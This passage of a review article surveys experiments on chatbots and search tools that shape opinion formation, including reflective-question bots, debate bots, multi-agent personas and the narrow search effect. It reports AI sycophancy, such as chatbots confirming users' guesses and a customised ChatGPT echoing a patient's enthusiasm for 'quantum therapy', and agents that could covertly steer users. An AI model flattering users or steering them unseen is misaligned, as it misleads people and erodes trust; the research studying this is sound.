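The prompts also made people more confident in their conclusions on both topics, but had no significant effect on how many sources they opened or how long they searched. Some prompts praised users who had clicked a source, with messages such as "Great job engaging with the sources!" Such praise may be enough to raise people's confidence in their conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are sound. Singh and colleagues say further work needs to check whether the extra confidence was justified.

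### Chatbots that leave the reasoning to the user

Some recent chatbots give almost no information and mostly examine what the user already thinks. The idea predates most of the experiments. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) proposed assistants that ask reflective questions based on expert knowledge, and tested them in a lab study with 80 people.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on political questions, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They assigned each of 1,173 Americans one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. After reading a short neutral briefing, one group spent seven minutes with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to help people state their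 view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side or praising anyone's position. A second group answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, according to an index that scores messages on giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. About 62 percent of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. The written questions had no detectable effect on discussion quality, and they left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. Okuse and Yamamoto similarly found that a list did little while a bot changed behaviour. In both studies, static text achieved less than a chatbot that covered similar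 ground. However, besides asking questions, Li and colleagues' chatbot could raise an opposing consideration itself, and it ended by helping the user sum up.

The researchers used the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, to run the chatbot and to score the group discussions, so it may have given higher scores when people repeated the chatbot's phrasing. The researchers compared its scores with those of a different Google model and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement.

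The chatbot also affected opinions, although it was instructed to stay neutral. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who reflected in writing and 17 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, opinions in all three groups had shifted by about the same amount and in similar directions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, but they warn that even a carefully designed neutral chatbot could do so unintentionally.

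That reassurance depends partly on the discussion, because people in the other two groups caught up only after they had talked to each other. The commuter at his computer has no such discussion, so if a chatbot's questions shift his view, the shift will probably last until he votes.

Questioning may also have effects that last beyond the conversation. People who did the humility exercises tested by Rieger, Bredius and colleagues rated themselves as humbler but then searched just as before. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested a longer exercise in which a chatbot explained intellectual humility, then asked people to apply it to situations and give their own examples. Among 400 participants, self-rated humility rose by 0.19 points more than in a control group on a seven-point scale, and the difference was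 the same two weeks later.

Such persistence would be consistent with a boost. But the experiment measured only how people rated themselves, so it is still unknown whether they would search differently.

Questions can also be unhelpful when people can't answer them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared ways for an AI to respond when people evaluate information that has a correct answer. People changed their initial answer 80 percent of the time when the AI gave them an answer, and 63 percent of the time when it asked Socratic questions, the lowest rate of any approach. Those who couldn't answer the questions tended to keep their original view. Li and colleagues' chatbot had no access to web search and told people who asked for facts to look them up. A chatbot shown beside search results could ask a question and then help people find evidence to answer it.

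### Who chooses the perspectives

A chatbot that asks about missing perspectives needs some idea of what a complete set would include. The designs differ in who decides this, and whoever does can influence the user without stating an opinion. This influence is harder to spot than that of a chatbot that takes a position.

| Design | Who chose the perspectives | Who chose the wording |
|---|---|---|
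| Okuse and Yamamoto's question bot | Organisers of earlier research tasks on search, who had defined subtopics for air pollution and travel in Vietnam | The researchers, who prepared the questions in advance |
| Yamamoto's suggestive endings | A language model that listed likely supporters and opponents, from which the system picked one of each at random | The researcher, who wrote the sentence around them |
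| Singh and colleagues' hand-sent prompts | The user | The researchers, who also judged when someone was stuck on one viewpoint |
| Singh and colleagues' MetaCues | The user | The researchers, with a language model choosing between encouragement and praise |
| Li and colleagues' reflection chatbot | The user, or the language model when it raised an opposing consideration | The language model, following the researchers' instructions |

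Yamamoto's researchers also compiled the list they used for scoring, so participants got no credit for ideas that weren't on it. The bot's choice of supporters and opponents can also affect what users ask. The commuter will probably ask about trade if the bot says that shopkeepers oppose the congestion charge, and about wages if it mentions cleaners who drive to work before the buses start. The random choice prevents the designer from always picking the least sympathetic opponent, but the language model still generates the list of people to choose from. In the version with links, the model also wrote these people's opinions, so users were reading a prediction of what a supporter or opponent would say.

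The question bot relies on prepared lists, which wouldn't exist for most topics. *ウェブ検索プロセスにおける意見形成を支援する問いかけ文の生成* (Okuse and Yamamoto, 2022) describes an earlier version that took perspectives from Bing's autocomplete suggestions. A language model trained on posts from a Japanese question-and-answer site then turned each suggestion into a question.

This approach produced some strange questions. One was whether a Covid vaccine or a blood clot was better. Another, generated from the suggestion "Covid vaccine why twice", was why people don't get two doses, which reverses the facts. For genetically modified food, one question was what cases there are of damage to health. It sounds natural but assumes that such cases exist, so someone who searches with it asks a one-sided question without meaning to. Four people rated the output for natural wording and for how well it would help someone understand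 the topic and form an opinion. They preferred questions for genetically modified food and bare keywords for the vaccine. They did not rate whether a question favoured one side.

Newer systems leave more of the choice of questions to language models. In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), one model writes several critical questions about a passage from a debate and a second picks the three it judges most useful. The essay tutor in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) also generates several candidates and selects one. It prefers questions that respond to what the student has just said, and it isn't allowed to offer arguments of its own. Users see only the selected questions, so they can't tell whether the rejected ones would have been harder on a particular side. Still, selection could filter out redundant questions. Some people who tried *Critical Inker* (2026), a writing assistant that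 questions the logic of a draft, felt that it asked about things they had already dealt with.

An open prompt such as "What perspectives might you be missing?" avoids most of this because it names no perspective. But people can only identify gaps they are already partly aware of. Several students in Singh and colleagues' study responded by looking for disadvantages, which anyone can think to do without knowing the subject. The same prompt would lead few people to consider intellectual property in a trade treaty. One student said the prompt would be more useful if it supplied the alternatives.

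Naming perspectives may also lead users to think that the bot has named all of them. If nobody put bus funding on the list, the bot will never ask about it, and the commuter may assume that he has covered everything once the questions stop. A designer could reduce this risk by showing the whole list beside the chat, saying who compiled it and letting users add to it. A list on its own did little to make people search in Okuse and Yamamoto's test, but its purpose here would be to let the commuter see that bus funding is missing.

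## Experiments with chatbots that argue or speak for several sides

If a chatbot only asks the commuter about bus funding, he has to find out for himself what supporters of the congestion charge would say about it, and he may not bother. Some designers therefore have the chatbot present the opposing arguments itself. It does so openly, to give him something to think about, unlike an assistant whose operator has told it to win users over.

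### Arguing with the user

*Debbie, the Debate Bot of the Future* (Rakshit, Bowden and colleagues, 2017) describes an early debating chatbot that picked its replies from stored conversations between people. Newer bots use a language model to write a reply to whatever the user has just said. This lets them debate almost any topic, but nobody checks their arguments before the user reads them.

A chatbot's style of arguing also affects how people respond. In 2024, Tanprasert and colleagues tested a chatbot that debated with people about YouTube videos they had watched. They varied the bot's social identity and its style of arguing, according to a seminar summary by 류 (2024), *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube*. According to *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a persuasive style encouraged people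 to reflect on their own views, while a quarrelsome one led them to strengthen their counterarguments. Some users felt that the bot was arguing for the sake of it.

In an experiment, Song and colleagues asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student gave an opinion and a reason, then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with one of three chatbots running on GPT-3.5. The opposing bot disagreed with whatever the student said and gave a counterargument. The reinforcing bot agreed and added a supporting argument, and the balanced bot gave one argument for the student's view and one against. Afterwards, the students discussed the same question by text with a member of the research team, who began by disagreeing and gradually moved towards consensus.

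| | Opposing bot | Reinforcing bot | Balanced bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27 | 27 | 29 |
| Changed their stance after the chatbot | 59% | 33% | 31% |
| Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 | 4.56 | 5.17 | 5.49 |
| Replies that agreed with the person they talked to next | 31% | 49% | 39% |

The opposing bot changed more minds than the balanced one (p < .05), but its lead over the reinforcing bot was not significant. Even the first result is weak, because the p-value calculated from the published counts is about .03 and the researchers made three such comparisons. When they compared the students' later replies, they corrected for making multiple comparisons by requiring p < .0167, a threshold the result on opinions would have missed.

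The measure was also loose, since going from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. A third of the students whose bot agreed with everything they said also changed their stance, so some of the changes probably came from students thinking again. No group read the same arguments as a plain list, so we can't tell whether arguing with a bot had more effect than reading would have.

The drop in trust is clearer, though it may not be a bad thing. Two of the three trust questions were about whether the bot's advice seemed impartial or objective, and a bot that contradicts everything you say is neither. The reinforcing bot was just as one-sided, yet students trusted it significantly more than the opposing one. People seem to notice a slant more readily when it goes against them, so a commuter whose chatbot always agrees that the charge is a bad idea may see little reason to doubt the bot.

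Some of the distrust came from a flaw in the design. The opposing bot was told to disagree with the user rather than defend a fixed position, so it could switch sides when the user did. Two students noticed it switching, and one of them called it unreliable because of this. Three students found it pushy or rigid. If the bot had said it was playing devil's advocate, the students would at least have had an explanation. Song and colleagues suggest using several agents, each with a fixed view, so that none has to change sides.

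They also warn that few people build their identity around economic growth and the environment. The commuter already resents the congestion charge, so constant opposition from the chatbot might only help him rehearse his case.

### Exploring a map of arguments

In *Towards Breaking the Self-imposed Filter Bubble in Argumentative Dialogues*, Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues (2023) built a system to guide people through a debate rather than to win it. The system uses a tree of 72 arguments and claims from a debating website. The claim at the top is that marriage is an outdated institution, and every statement below it supports or attacks the one directly above. In a tree about the congestion charge, "the charge would hurt shops" might have "people who come by bus also spend money" beneath it as an attack.

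The user asks aloud for an argument for or against, and the system reads one out. Because the user normally names the side, they can easily tell which side the argument supports. They can then say that they prefer the argument, reject it, already know it or think it is false.

For the first five requests, the system gives users what they ask for. It then estimates how likely the user is to be in a "self-imposed filter bubble", the researchers' term for habitually exploring only what fits one's views. The estimate is based on how evenly the user has heard both sides, how much of the material was new, how relevant the user finds each subtopic, and how many arguments the user has called false. If the user seems stuck in a bubble, the system replaces the requested argument with a related one that broadens what they have heard, and explains why. Otherwise, it continues to provide what the user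 requests.

Aicher and colleagues tested this on 30 people, while another 30 used a version that followed their requests and interests. Both groups heard about 22 arguments over 34 minutes. In the second group, only 15 percent of requests were for arguments against the person's own opinion, compared with 43 percent of the requests that named a side in the group with replacements. Eleven people in the group with replacements switched sides, compared with two in the other. An exact test on those counts gives p of about .01.

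The increase in requests for the other side is encouraging because users made those requests themselves. But they may have learned that the system would often replace an argument they liked, and stopped insisting. Many did stop naming a side towards the end. The researchers also report better scores on their filter-bubble measure, but this is weak evidence because the system chose arguments to raise two of the measure's four components.

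The replacements caused some friction, with people rejecting arguments 65 times, compared with three times in the other group. But a rejection may only mean that someone found an argument unconvincing, and people asked to go back to the previous argument only eight times. Their interest in the topic rose from 3.47 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, while in the other group it fell from 3.67 to 3.20. For this topic and these volunteers, the wider exposure seems worth the irritation. Occasionally replacing an argument and giving a reason may also irritate people less than contradicting every message, although neither research team compared the two.

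The system's overall strategy is less transparent. Participants knew that it might make its own suggestions and that they could go back, but the researchers didn't tell them that it was modelling their bias. It also treats every argument in its database as accurate. If a user calls one false, the system counts that as a sign of bias and may give the subtopic more weight, even though the user could well be right on a debated topic. This happened only nine times in the study, so it can't have affected the results much, but a public version would need a way for users to correct the map.

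### A group of agents with different views

A designer can create several characters, each with its own view, instead of having one voice present both sides. Park, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChoiceMates*, a tool for unfamiliar decisions such as buying a first camera. A beginner who asks for advice might meet a professional photographer who cares about image quality, a hobbyist who wants something light and a travel blogger who needs long battery life.

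A language model invents three to six of these agents and gives each a short description, a set of priorities and one recommended product. The software then searches Google for that product and passes the agent material from the top three sites, so the recommendation comes before the evidence. This does little harm when the product is a camera, but choosing an agent's position on the congestion charge first and searching for support afterwards would repeat the commuter's own bad habit.

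The user can then address all the agents or only certain ones, bring in new ones, or tell them to debate each other. Hovering over an agent shows its priorities and its choice. The user can also decide whether the agents have access to her saved preferences. If they do, the tool tends to bring in agents that share those preferences, which is convenient for shopping but risky on a debated topic.

Twelve people chose climbing shoes, a fabric shaver and a robot vacuum cleaner, using a different tool for each: ChoiceMates, ordinary web search or a commercial multi-agent tool. They felt more confident and satisfied with ChoiceMates than with web search, and rated their final choice more highly than with the commercial tool. The researchers didn't measure whether the choices were good. Participants also had no opinions to defend about products such as fabric shavers, so the test can't show how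 such agents would affect someone with a firm view. Park and colleagues suggest that the approach might extend to choosing whom to vote for if models get better at reasoning.

Park and colleagues warn that a company could sponsor an agent to steer people towards its product, and that when an agent retells material from the web, the user may not be able to see what evidence supports its opinion. ChoiceMates attached source links to products rather than to individual claims. The agents may also seem to have experience that no real person has had. One participant compared them to friends who knew the subject, though a single language model generated everything they said. The researchers recommend disclosing sponsorship, linking each claim to its source and letting users turn the personas off.

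Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the characters in *ConSearcher* more authentic by building them from Reddit posts and comments. In a test with 27 people, participants reported learning more than with two simpler chatbots, but some worried about too much personalisation. The characters are still composites, and a view that few Reddit users post about may not have a character to represent it.

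It is less clear that a group of agents helps people face views they dislike. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared a debate among several AI personas with a system that retrieved material for two opposing stances, and tracked readers' eye movements. After redoing their analysis in 2025, they found that the debate didn't significantly increase attention to opposing views or move people away from their prior beliefs, though it did seem to weaken the link between people's thinking tendencies and their bias. Because the comparison system also showed both sides, the result suggests that turning the sides into characters adds little to exposure, not that exposure itself is useless.

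Debate has done better on questions with correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI debaters argued opposite sides than after a single AI adviser gave its view. This held even for people with strong prior beliefs. One of the two debaters must have been defending the wrong answer, so arguing for a false claim doesn't necessarily mislead people if a competent opponent argues back. Researchers can't score accuracy this way on policy questions such as whether a city should have a congestion charge.

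### Three agents on school uniforms

Suppose a school asks parents to vote on introducing a uniform, and a mother with no firm view consults a chatbot with three agents called Ana, Ben and Cleo. The designer has four points for them to make, all true of this school. A uniform would make differences in family income less visible and save time in the mornings. It would also cost £90 a year and take away one way for pupils to express themselves.

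| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Apparent balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | For: income | For: mornings | Against: cost and self-expression | Two to one for uniforms |
| Second version | For: income and mornings | Against: cost | Against: self-expression | Two to one against |

The mother reads the same four points in both versions, but the majority changes sides. Wording can tilt the conversation further, again without any factual error. Describing £90 a year as "less than £2 a week" makes it sound much cheaper. If Ben adds "I agree with Ana", he appears to offer a second opinion, although the same language model generates both characters' lines.

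There is evidence that the number of agents in a conversation matters. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in every group, so only the number of agents presenting them differed. The agents always agreed with each other, and they supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

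When agents disagreed with participants, those who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who heard the same arguments from a single agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Participants knew they were talking to AI, yet those who talked to several agents reported more pressure to agree. Five agents were not clearly more persuasive than three, and more people rejected what the five said. But when the agents agreed with participants, participants' views became more extreme with five agents than with three.

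Each group had only about 30 people, and the number of agents made a significant difference to opinion change on just one topic when the researchers analyzed the topics separately. They also used agents that all agreed, because agreement within a group strengthens social pressure. Ana, Ben and Cleo disagree, so a two-to-one majority may influence the mother less. Still, designers can't assume that splitting one side's case between two agents is harmless.

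Giving each side one agent would even out the numbers, but it could create a false balance. Suppose ten good studies have tested whether uniforms improve grades, and nine found no effect. With one agent for each answer, the tenth study would get half the conversation. Rieger and colleagues raised the same problem about climate change, and two equally fluent speakers would make it worse. Yet giving the majority nine agents would put the mother under group pressure. It would be better to report all ten studies in one neutral statement, with links, before any agent speaks.

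Counting studies can't settle whether making income differences less visible matters more than letting pupils express themselves, because that depends on what the mother values. Agents are more useful here because they can show her how someone with other priorities would decide. The chatbot should tell her that the number of agents doesn't reflect how many parents or experts hold each view, and let her see all four points without the characters. Before releasing it, the designer could randomly assign parents to the two versions in the table. If the two groups voted differently, the arrangement of the agents would be swaying them, since both versions contain the same arguments.

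## Experiments on one-sided questions and broadened answers

Most of the chatbots described so far step in after the user has asked a question, and a one-sided question may already have tilted the answer. Leung and Urminsky call this the narrow search effect. In their account, people's beliefs influence the words they search with, search tools favour results relevant to those words, and the resulting answer leaves the beliefs unchanged. This can happen even if everyone who types the same words gets the same results, unlike a filter bubble, in which a platform learns a person's tastes and selects material to match.

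The researchers tested the chain in 21 studies with 9,906 people and preregistered 14 of the studies. Participants used Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and search tools the researchers had built.

### From belief to query

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote the query they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated which way each query leaned. On every topic, queries tended to lean toward what people already believed, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. Among another 713 people, who named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

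These correlations are modest, with belief accounting for about 2 to 12 percent of the variation in query direction. Most queries didn't lean either way, and the share that did ranged from 9 percent for crime rates to 34 percent for the economic effects of coronavirus. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* is therefore wrong to report that 90 percent of people unknowingly word their searches to reinforce their beliefs. That figure probably comes from a different result, which Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs* describes correctly. When the researchers asked people why they had chosen their words, generally fewer than 10 percent said they wanted to confirm what they believed.

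People may not know or admit their motives, and some do search for evidence to support what they already believe. *When the source is a bot* describes a participant who was already sure that disposable bamboo utensils were bad for the planet. After finishing the research and forming a recommendation, this person said, "I have to find some disadvantages", and searched for "bamboo utensils disadvantages". The paper reports that the same 16 people showed confirmation bias with both Google and Bing's chatbot, so the habit seems to carry over from one tool to the other.

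### From query to belief

To test whether the wording of a search affects people's opinions, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions. The two groups should have started with similar views on average, so a difference afterwards must come from the assigned search.

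In a separate study, 774 people instead read ChatGPT's reply to one of these phrases, without chatting with it. The table gives each effect as the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Topic | Queries that leaned one way | Correlation of belief and query | Effect of opposite Google results | Effect of opposite ChatGPT replies |
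|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | Misprinted |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| A food or drink of the person's choice | Not reported | 0.34 | 0.35 (recalculated) | Not tested |

Two of the published effect sizes can't be right. The caffeine effect for ChatGPT appears as 0.1 with p < .001, but with only about 97 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The true figure must be around 0.5 or higher. For the food or drink study, the article reports an effect of 1.97, but the test statistic implies about 0.35. Neither error changes the direction of the results, but anyone who quotes the 1.97 will greatly overstate how much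 people's views changed.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers told 251 people that they were seeing results from a search about caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same balanced page. The three groups' beliefs didn't differ detectably (p = .52), which suggests that the content of the results is what changes beliefs. Search results can also affect behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 percent of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

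The ChatGPT replies changed people's views even though they mentioned the other side. The reply about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky says the replies typically gave about three detailed paragraphs on what the user had asked and then a short caveat, and he concludes that such a caveat is not enough. Readers seem to respond to how much evidence they see for each side. But nobody in the study read the same reply without its caveat, so the caveat may still have reduced the effect.

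### How much depends on the wording

In a further study, Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people how healthy they thought caffeine was and had each write a search query. About half then searched Google using the query they had written, and the rest used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterward, everyone rated again how healthy they thought caffeine was.

Among people who used their own queries, earlier belief predicted later belief with a coefficient of 0.64, so two people who began one point apart would finish about 0.64 points apart. With the broad query, the coefficient was 0.55. The researchers also estimated the part of the link that ran through wording, in which earlier belief slants the query and the slanted query affects later belief, at 0.045.

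The published 0.64 appears to leave out that last part. The statistics are consistent with a model that already accounts for the query's direction, and adding back the 0.045 gives a difference of about 0.14 between the two groups, which matches the one the researchers report in a separate test (p = .029). If so, the slant of people's queries explains about 7 percent of the link between their earlier and later beliefs, while making everyone search broadly removed about a fifth of that link. The second estimate is imprecise, ranging from almost nothing to about two fifths.

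The broad query might do more than cancel the measured slant. A single rating of a short phrase is crude and probably misses some of the slant. Ordinary queries can also return one-sided results. The researchers found that results for the most common caffeine searches on Google leaned more towards risks than results for a broad query did. The broad query may therefore have shown new material even to people whose own wording was neutral.

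About four fifths of the persistence remained when everyone used the same query, so it is easy to read too much into the random-assignment results. People assigned opposite queries about caffeine ended up 1.55 points apart on a seven-point scale. But in ordinary searching, few people write such lopsided queries, and their beliefs only weakly predict which ones they write. The choice of query therefore does little to reinforce existing beliefs.

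What remains after the answer is broadened isn't necessarily bias. Someone who sleeps badly after coffee has evidence that the search results don't contain, and it would be odd for them to abandon it after one search. Others may have read the balanced results and discounted the half they disliked. Leung and Urminsky distinguish this kind of confirmation bias from the kind that affects how people word their searches, and a broader answer doesn't directly prevent it. The commuter has a grievance as well as a badly worded question, so fixing the question may be the smaller part of helping them form an opinion.

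### Searching again, thinking again and broader results

A second search, the simplest remedy for one-sided questions, showed no benefit in a study of 130 people. Half of them made a second search about caffeine, and their final beliefs were no less correlated with their original ones (0.73) than those of people who did not (0.58). The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Participants also chose their own second query, as users would if a chatbot told them to look further.

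Asking people to imagine the opposite search worked better. The researchers gave 431 people a query about either caffeine's benefits or its risks. They asked some people before the search to consider how their beliefs might differ if they had used the other query, and asked the rest only after they had given their opinions. The gap between the benefits and risks groups was 0.87 points when the question came before the search and 1.67 when it came after people gave their opinions.

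Leung and Urminsky present the remaining gap as a sign of how little users can do for themselves. Scientific American reports that pointing out bias in search terms had only a small effect. Yet one question cut the gap by almost half, which is a substantial effect for a sentence of text. The harder problem is that participants had received an obviously slanted query with an obvious opposite. Someone who writes "congestion charge effect on small businesses" may see no slant to correct.

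The researchers then tried changing the answers without telling users. In one study, 770 people searched for how age affects thinking ability. Those who got results covering both sides had a more positive view of ageing, on average, than those who got results for their own query (3.88 versus 3.28). In a smaller study of caffeine, alternating results for the user's query with results for a broad one raised the average rating from 4.22 to 4.72 (p = .036).

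The chatbot version of the study had 793 participants. Each asked a question about age and mental ability and got a ChatGPT answer of up to about 250 words. ChatGPT had hidden instructions to give one group the most relevant and accurate answer (narrow) and the other a balanced view with pros and cons and several perspectives (broad). The average belief was 3.98 after the broad answer and 3.40 after the narrow one (p < .001), a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. People rated the two kinds of answer about equally useful and relevant, and the sample was big enough to detect a large drop in either rating.

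This is good evidence that a chatbot can give broader answers without annoying its users, at least over one question. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that changing the algorithm works better than prompting the user. No experiment compared the two approaches, and the studies measured different outcomes. The imagining study measured how far apart people's beliefs were after opposite queries, whereas the broadening studies measured whether the average belief after a broadened answer differed from the average after an ordinary one.

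Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, put more weight on preparing users. They wrote messages as a frightened patient drawn to "quantum therapy" and sent them to two versions of ChatGPT. The standard version, running the model o1, pointed out the lack of scientific support. A custom version, which they had set up in a few steps to be more engaging, echoed the patient's enthusiasm. One invented conversation can't show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness in relying on the provider, because a user who dislikes broad answers can switch to a chatbot that doesn't give them.

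### Whether the changed beliefs are better

Leung and Urminsky found that people who read a broader answer gave higher ratings on average, which they call "belief updating". The term suggests an improvement, but the study didn't score anyone's accuracy. If most mental abilities do decline with age, the people who read the narrow answer may have been closer to the truth. The study also reports people's ratings only from after the chatbot's answer, so it's unclear whether people who started with opposite views ended closer together.

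Broadening also did not simply make people more moderate, contrary to what Dolan (2025) suggests in *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*. In the smaller caffeine study, the average rose from 4.22 to 4.72, which is away from the midpoint if the scale ran from 1 to 7 as in the earlier studies.

Searching for more information can change beliefs for better or worse, depending on what people find. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, looking a story up online made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate true news as true, but also 5.7 points more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching reduced belief in misinformation about Koreans living in Japan, even when the researchers told people to look for support for it. The same searches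 also left people feeling less warmly towards South Korea.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, built on the narrow search effect with a task that has a right answer. They start from a user who has seen some evidence, d₀, and settled on a hypothesis, h\*. An unbiased source would draw its next example from the real process, p(d | truth), and enough such examples would lead the user to the right answer. An agreeable chatbot draws examples that fit the user's guess, p(d | h\*). A user who takes them for independent evidence will grow surer of the guess, even if the user reasons perfectly and has no wish to be right. Averaged over the guesses that users might enter, however, belief in any hypothesis h stays where it was:

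E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here d₁ is the chatbot's example. A crowd of such users gets no closer to the truth, while each of them becomes more confident.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 from further examples that GPT-5.1 supplied. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but a typical guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot that tends to agree with users can offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9 percent of people found the rule, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it. More people dropped out of that group before giving a final confidence rating, so the comparison of confidence is less reliable than the comparison of how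 many people found the rule.

Only 14.1 percent of people found the rule when they were shown examples chosen to contradict their guesses. The most useful chatbot ignored the guesses, which is a reason to broaden answers rather than oppose people's views. This is better evidence for broadened answers than the change in average beliefs about ageing, but it applies only to the parts of a dispute that have a right answer.

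Another limit is that the topics were mild. Leung and Urminsky expect the effect, and the benefit of broadening, only where people's beliefs shape their queries, the wording changes the results and people are willing to change their minds. They chose caffeine partly because opinions about it change easily, and they left Biden's name out of the study on ageing to avoid triggering party loyalties. In the ranking experiment by Rieger, Kulane and colleagues, people with strong attitudes to topics such as abortion barely changed their views. Commuters who pay the charge every morning may also have strong attitudes and be harder to persuade than people asking about caffeine.

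Users also didn't know that the chatbot had broadened their answers, which raises an ethical question and affects how to read the ratings. They judged one answer with nothing to compare it with and no reason to suspect that it went beyond their question. When the system built by Aicher and colleagues openly replaced the arguments users had requested, users rejected far more of what they heard. A chatbot that told users it had widened their question might do worse than one that didn't, or it might do better by teaching them to notice their own wording.

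### Newer models and what counts as a broad answer

The ChatGPT studies used models that are now old, but later research has tested some of the same steps on newer ones. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same summaries of clinical trials with questions worded in opposite ways, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers gave the same conclusion about the evidence 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when the researchers asked the same positive question twice.

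Wording therefore reduced agreement by about four points, and the other 24 points of disagreement came from chance variation between answers. The effect of wording grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing a view. *FramingQA* (2026) also found that nine openly available models could answer individual versions of a question accurately and still give different answers when the framing changed.

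The four points probably understate the effect in live search, because Yun and colleagues fixed the sources in advance. Normally the question also determines which documents the system retrieves. A chat interface may bias retrieval further. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people who looked for events through chat saw a narrower range of the available events.

These questions also differ from the ones that Leung and Urminsky assigned. Asking whether a treatment works should get the same answer as asking whether it doesn't, but "caffeine health benefits" and "caffeine health risks" should get different answers because they are requests for different information. The psychologist Stafford makes this point in *Confirmation bias in search*, after asking Google whether Sheffield was a safe city and whether it was an unsafe one. The first answer was that Sheffield is one of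 the safest major cities in the UK, and the second was that it is the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire. Both could be true, because Sheffield is the only major city there. Other people who tried the same thing got answers that agreed, and Stafford admits that he had stopped looking once he found an example that suited him.

Sometimes a narrow answer is all a question needs. The argument for broader answers relies on the finding that few people want only confirmation, and it applies only when there is something worth adding. Urminsky warns in the Chicago Booth Review interview that broadening a search about where Barack Obama was born could bring in conspiracy theories. In the chatbot study, the instruction to cover "pros and cons" left the choice of points to ChatGPT. A chatbot has the same power over perspectives when it picks which questions to ask.

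One alternative is to broaden the question where the user can see it. An early AI version of Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" and displayed the new query. Urminsky says the narrow search effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing didn't broaden queries consistently, and the effect persisted in the researchers' Bing experiment on caffeine.

Leung and Urminsky also suggest a "Search Broadly" button. In a survey of 101 people, 84 percent said they would be interested in using one. That doesn't show they would use it, and Urminsky concedes that people might not press it very often. He still thinks it would be worth having, because a button that offers different results reminds people that someone chose the results they are seeing.

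## Experiments comparing chatbots with search pages and with citizen deliberation

Leung and Urminsky broadened the chatbot's answer without changing the user's question. But people may also word their questions differently when they move from a search box to a chat window. The commuter might type the neutral phrase "congestion charge shops" into a search engine, but write a chatbot a whole sentence about how the charge is killing the high street.

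Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran an early test of this with 115 Americans and a chatbot built on GPT-4.

### The same documents through a search page and a chat

Each participant got one of three policy questions: whether the US should provide universal health care, whether cities that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement should receive federal money, or whether to cancel student debt. The researchers collected 47 documents on each question, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. Forty people searched them through an ordinary results page. Another 38 used a chatbot that was instructed to stay neutral and wrote answers from the same documents, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. Everyone had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay.

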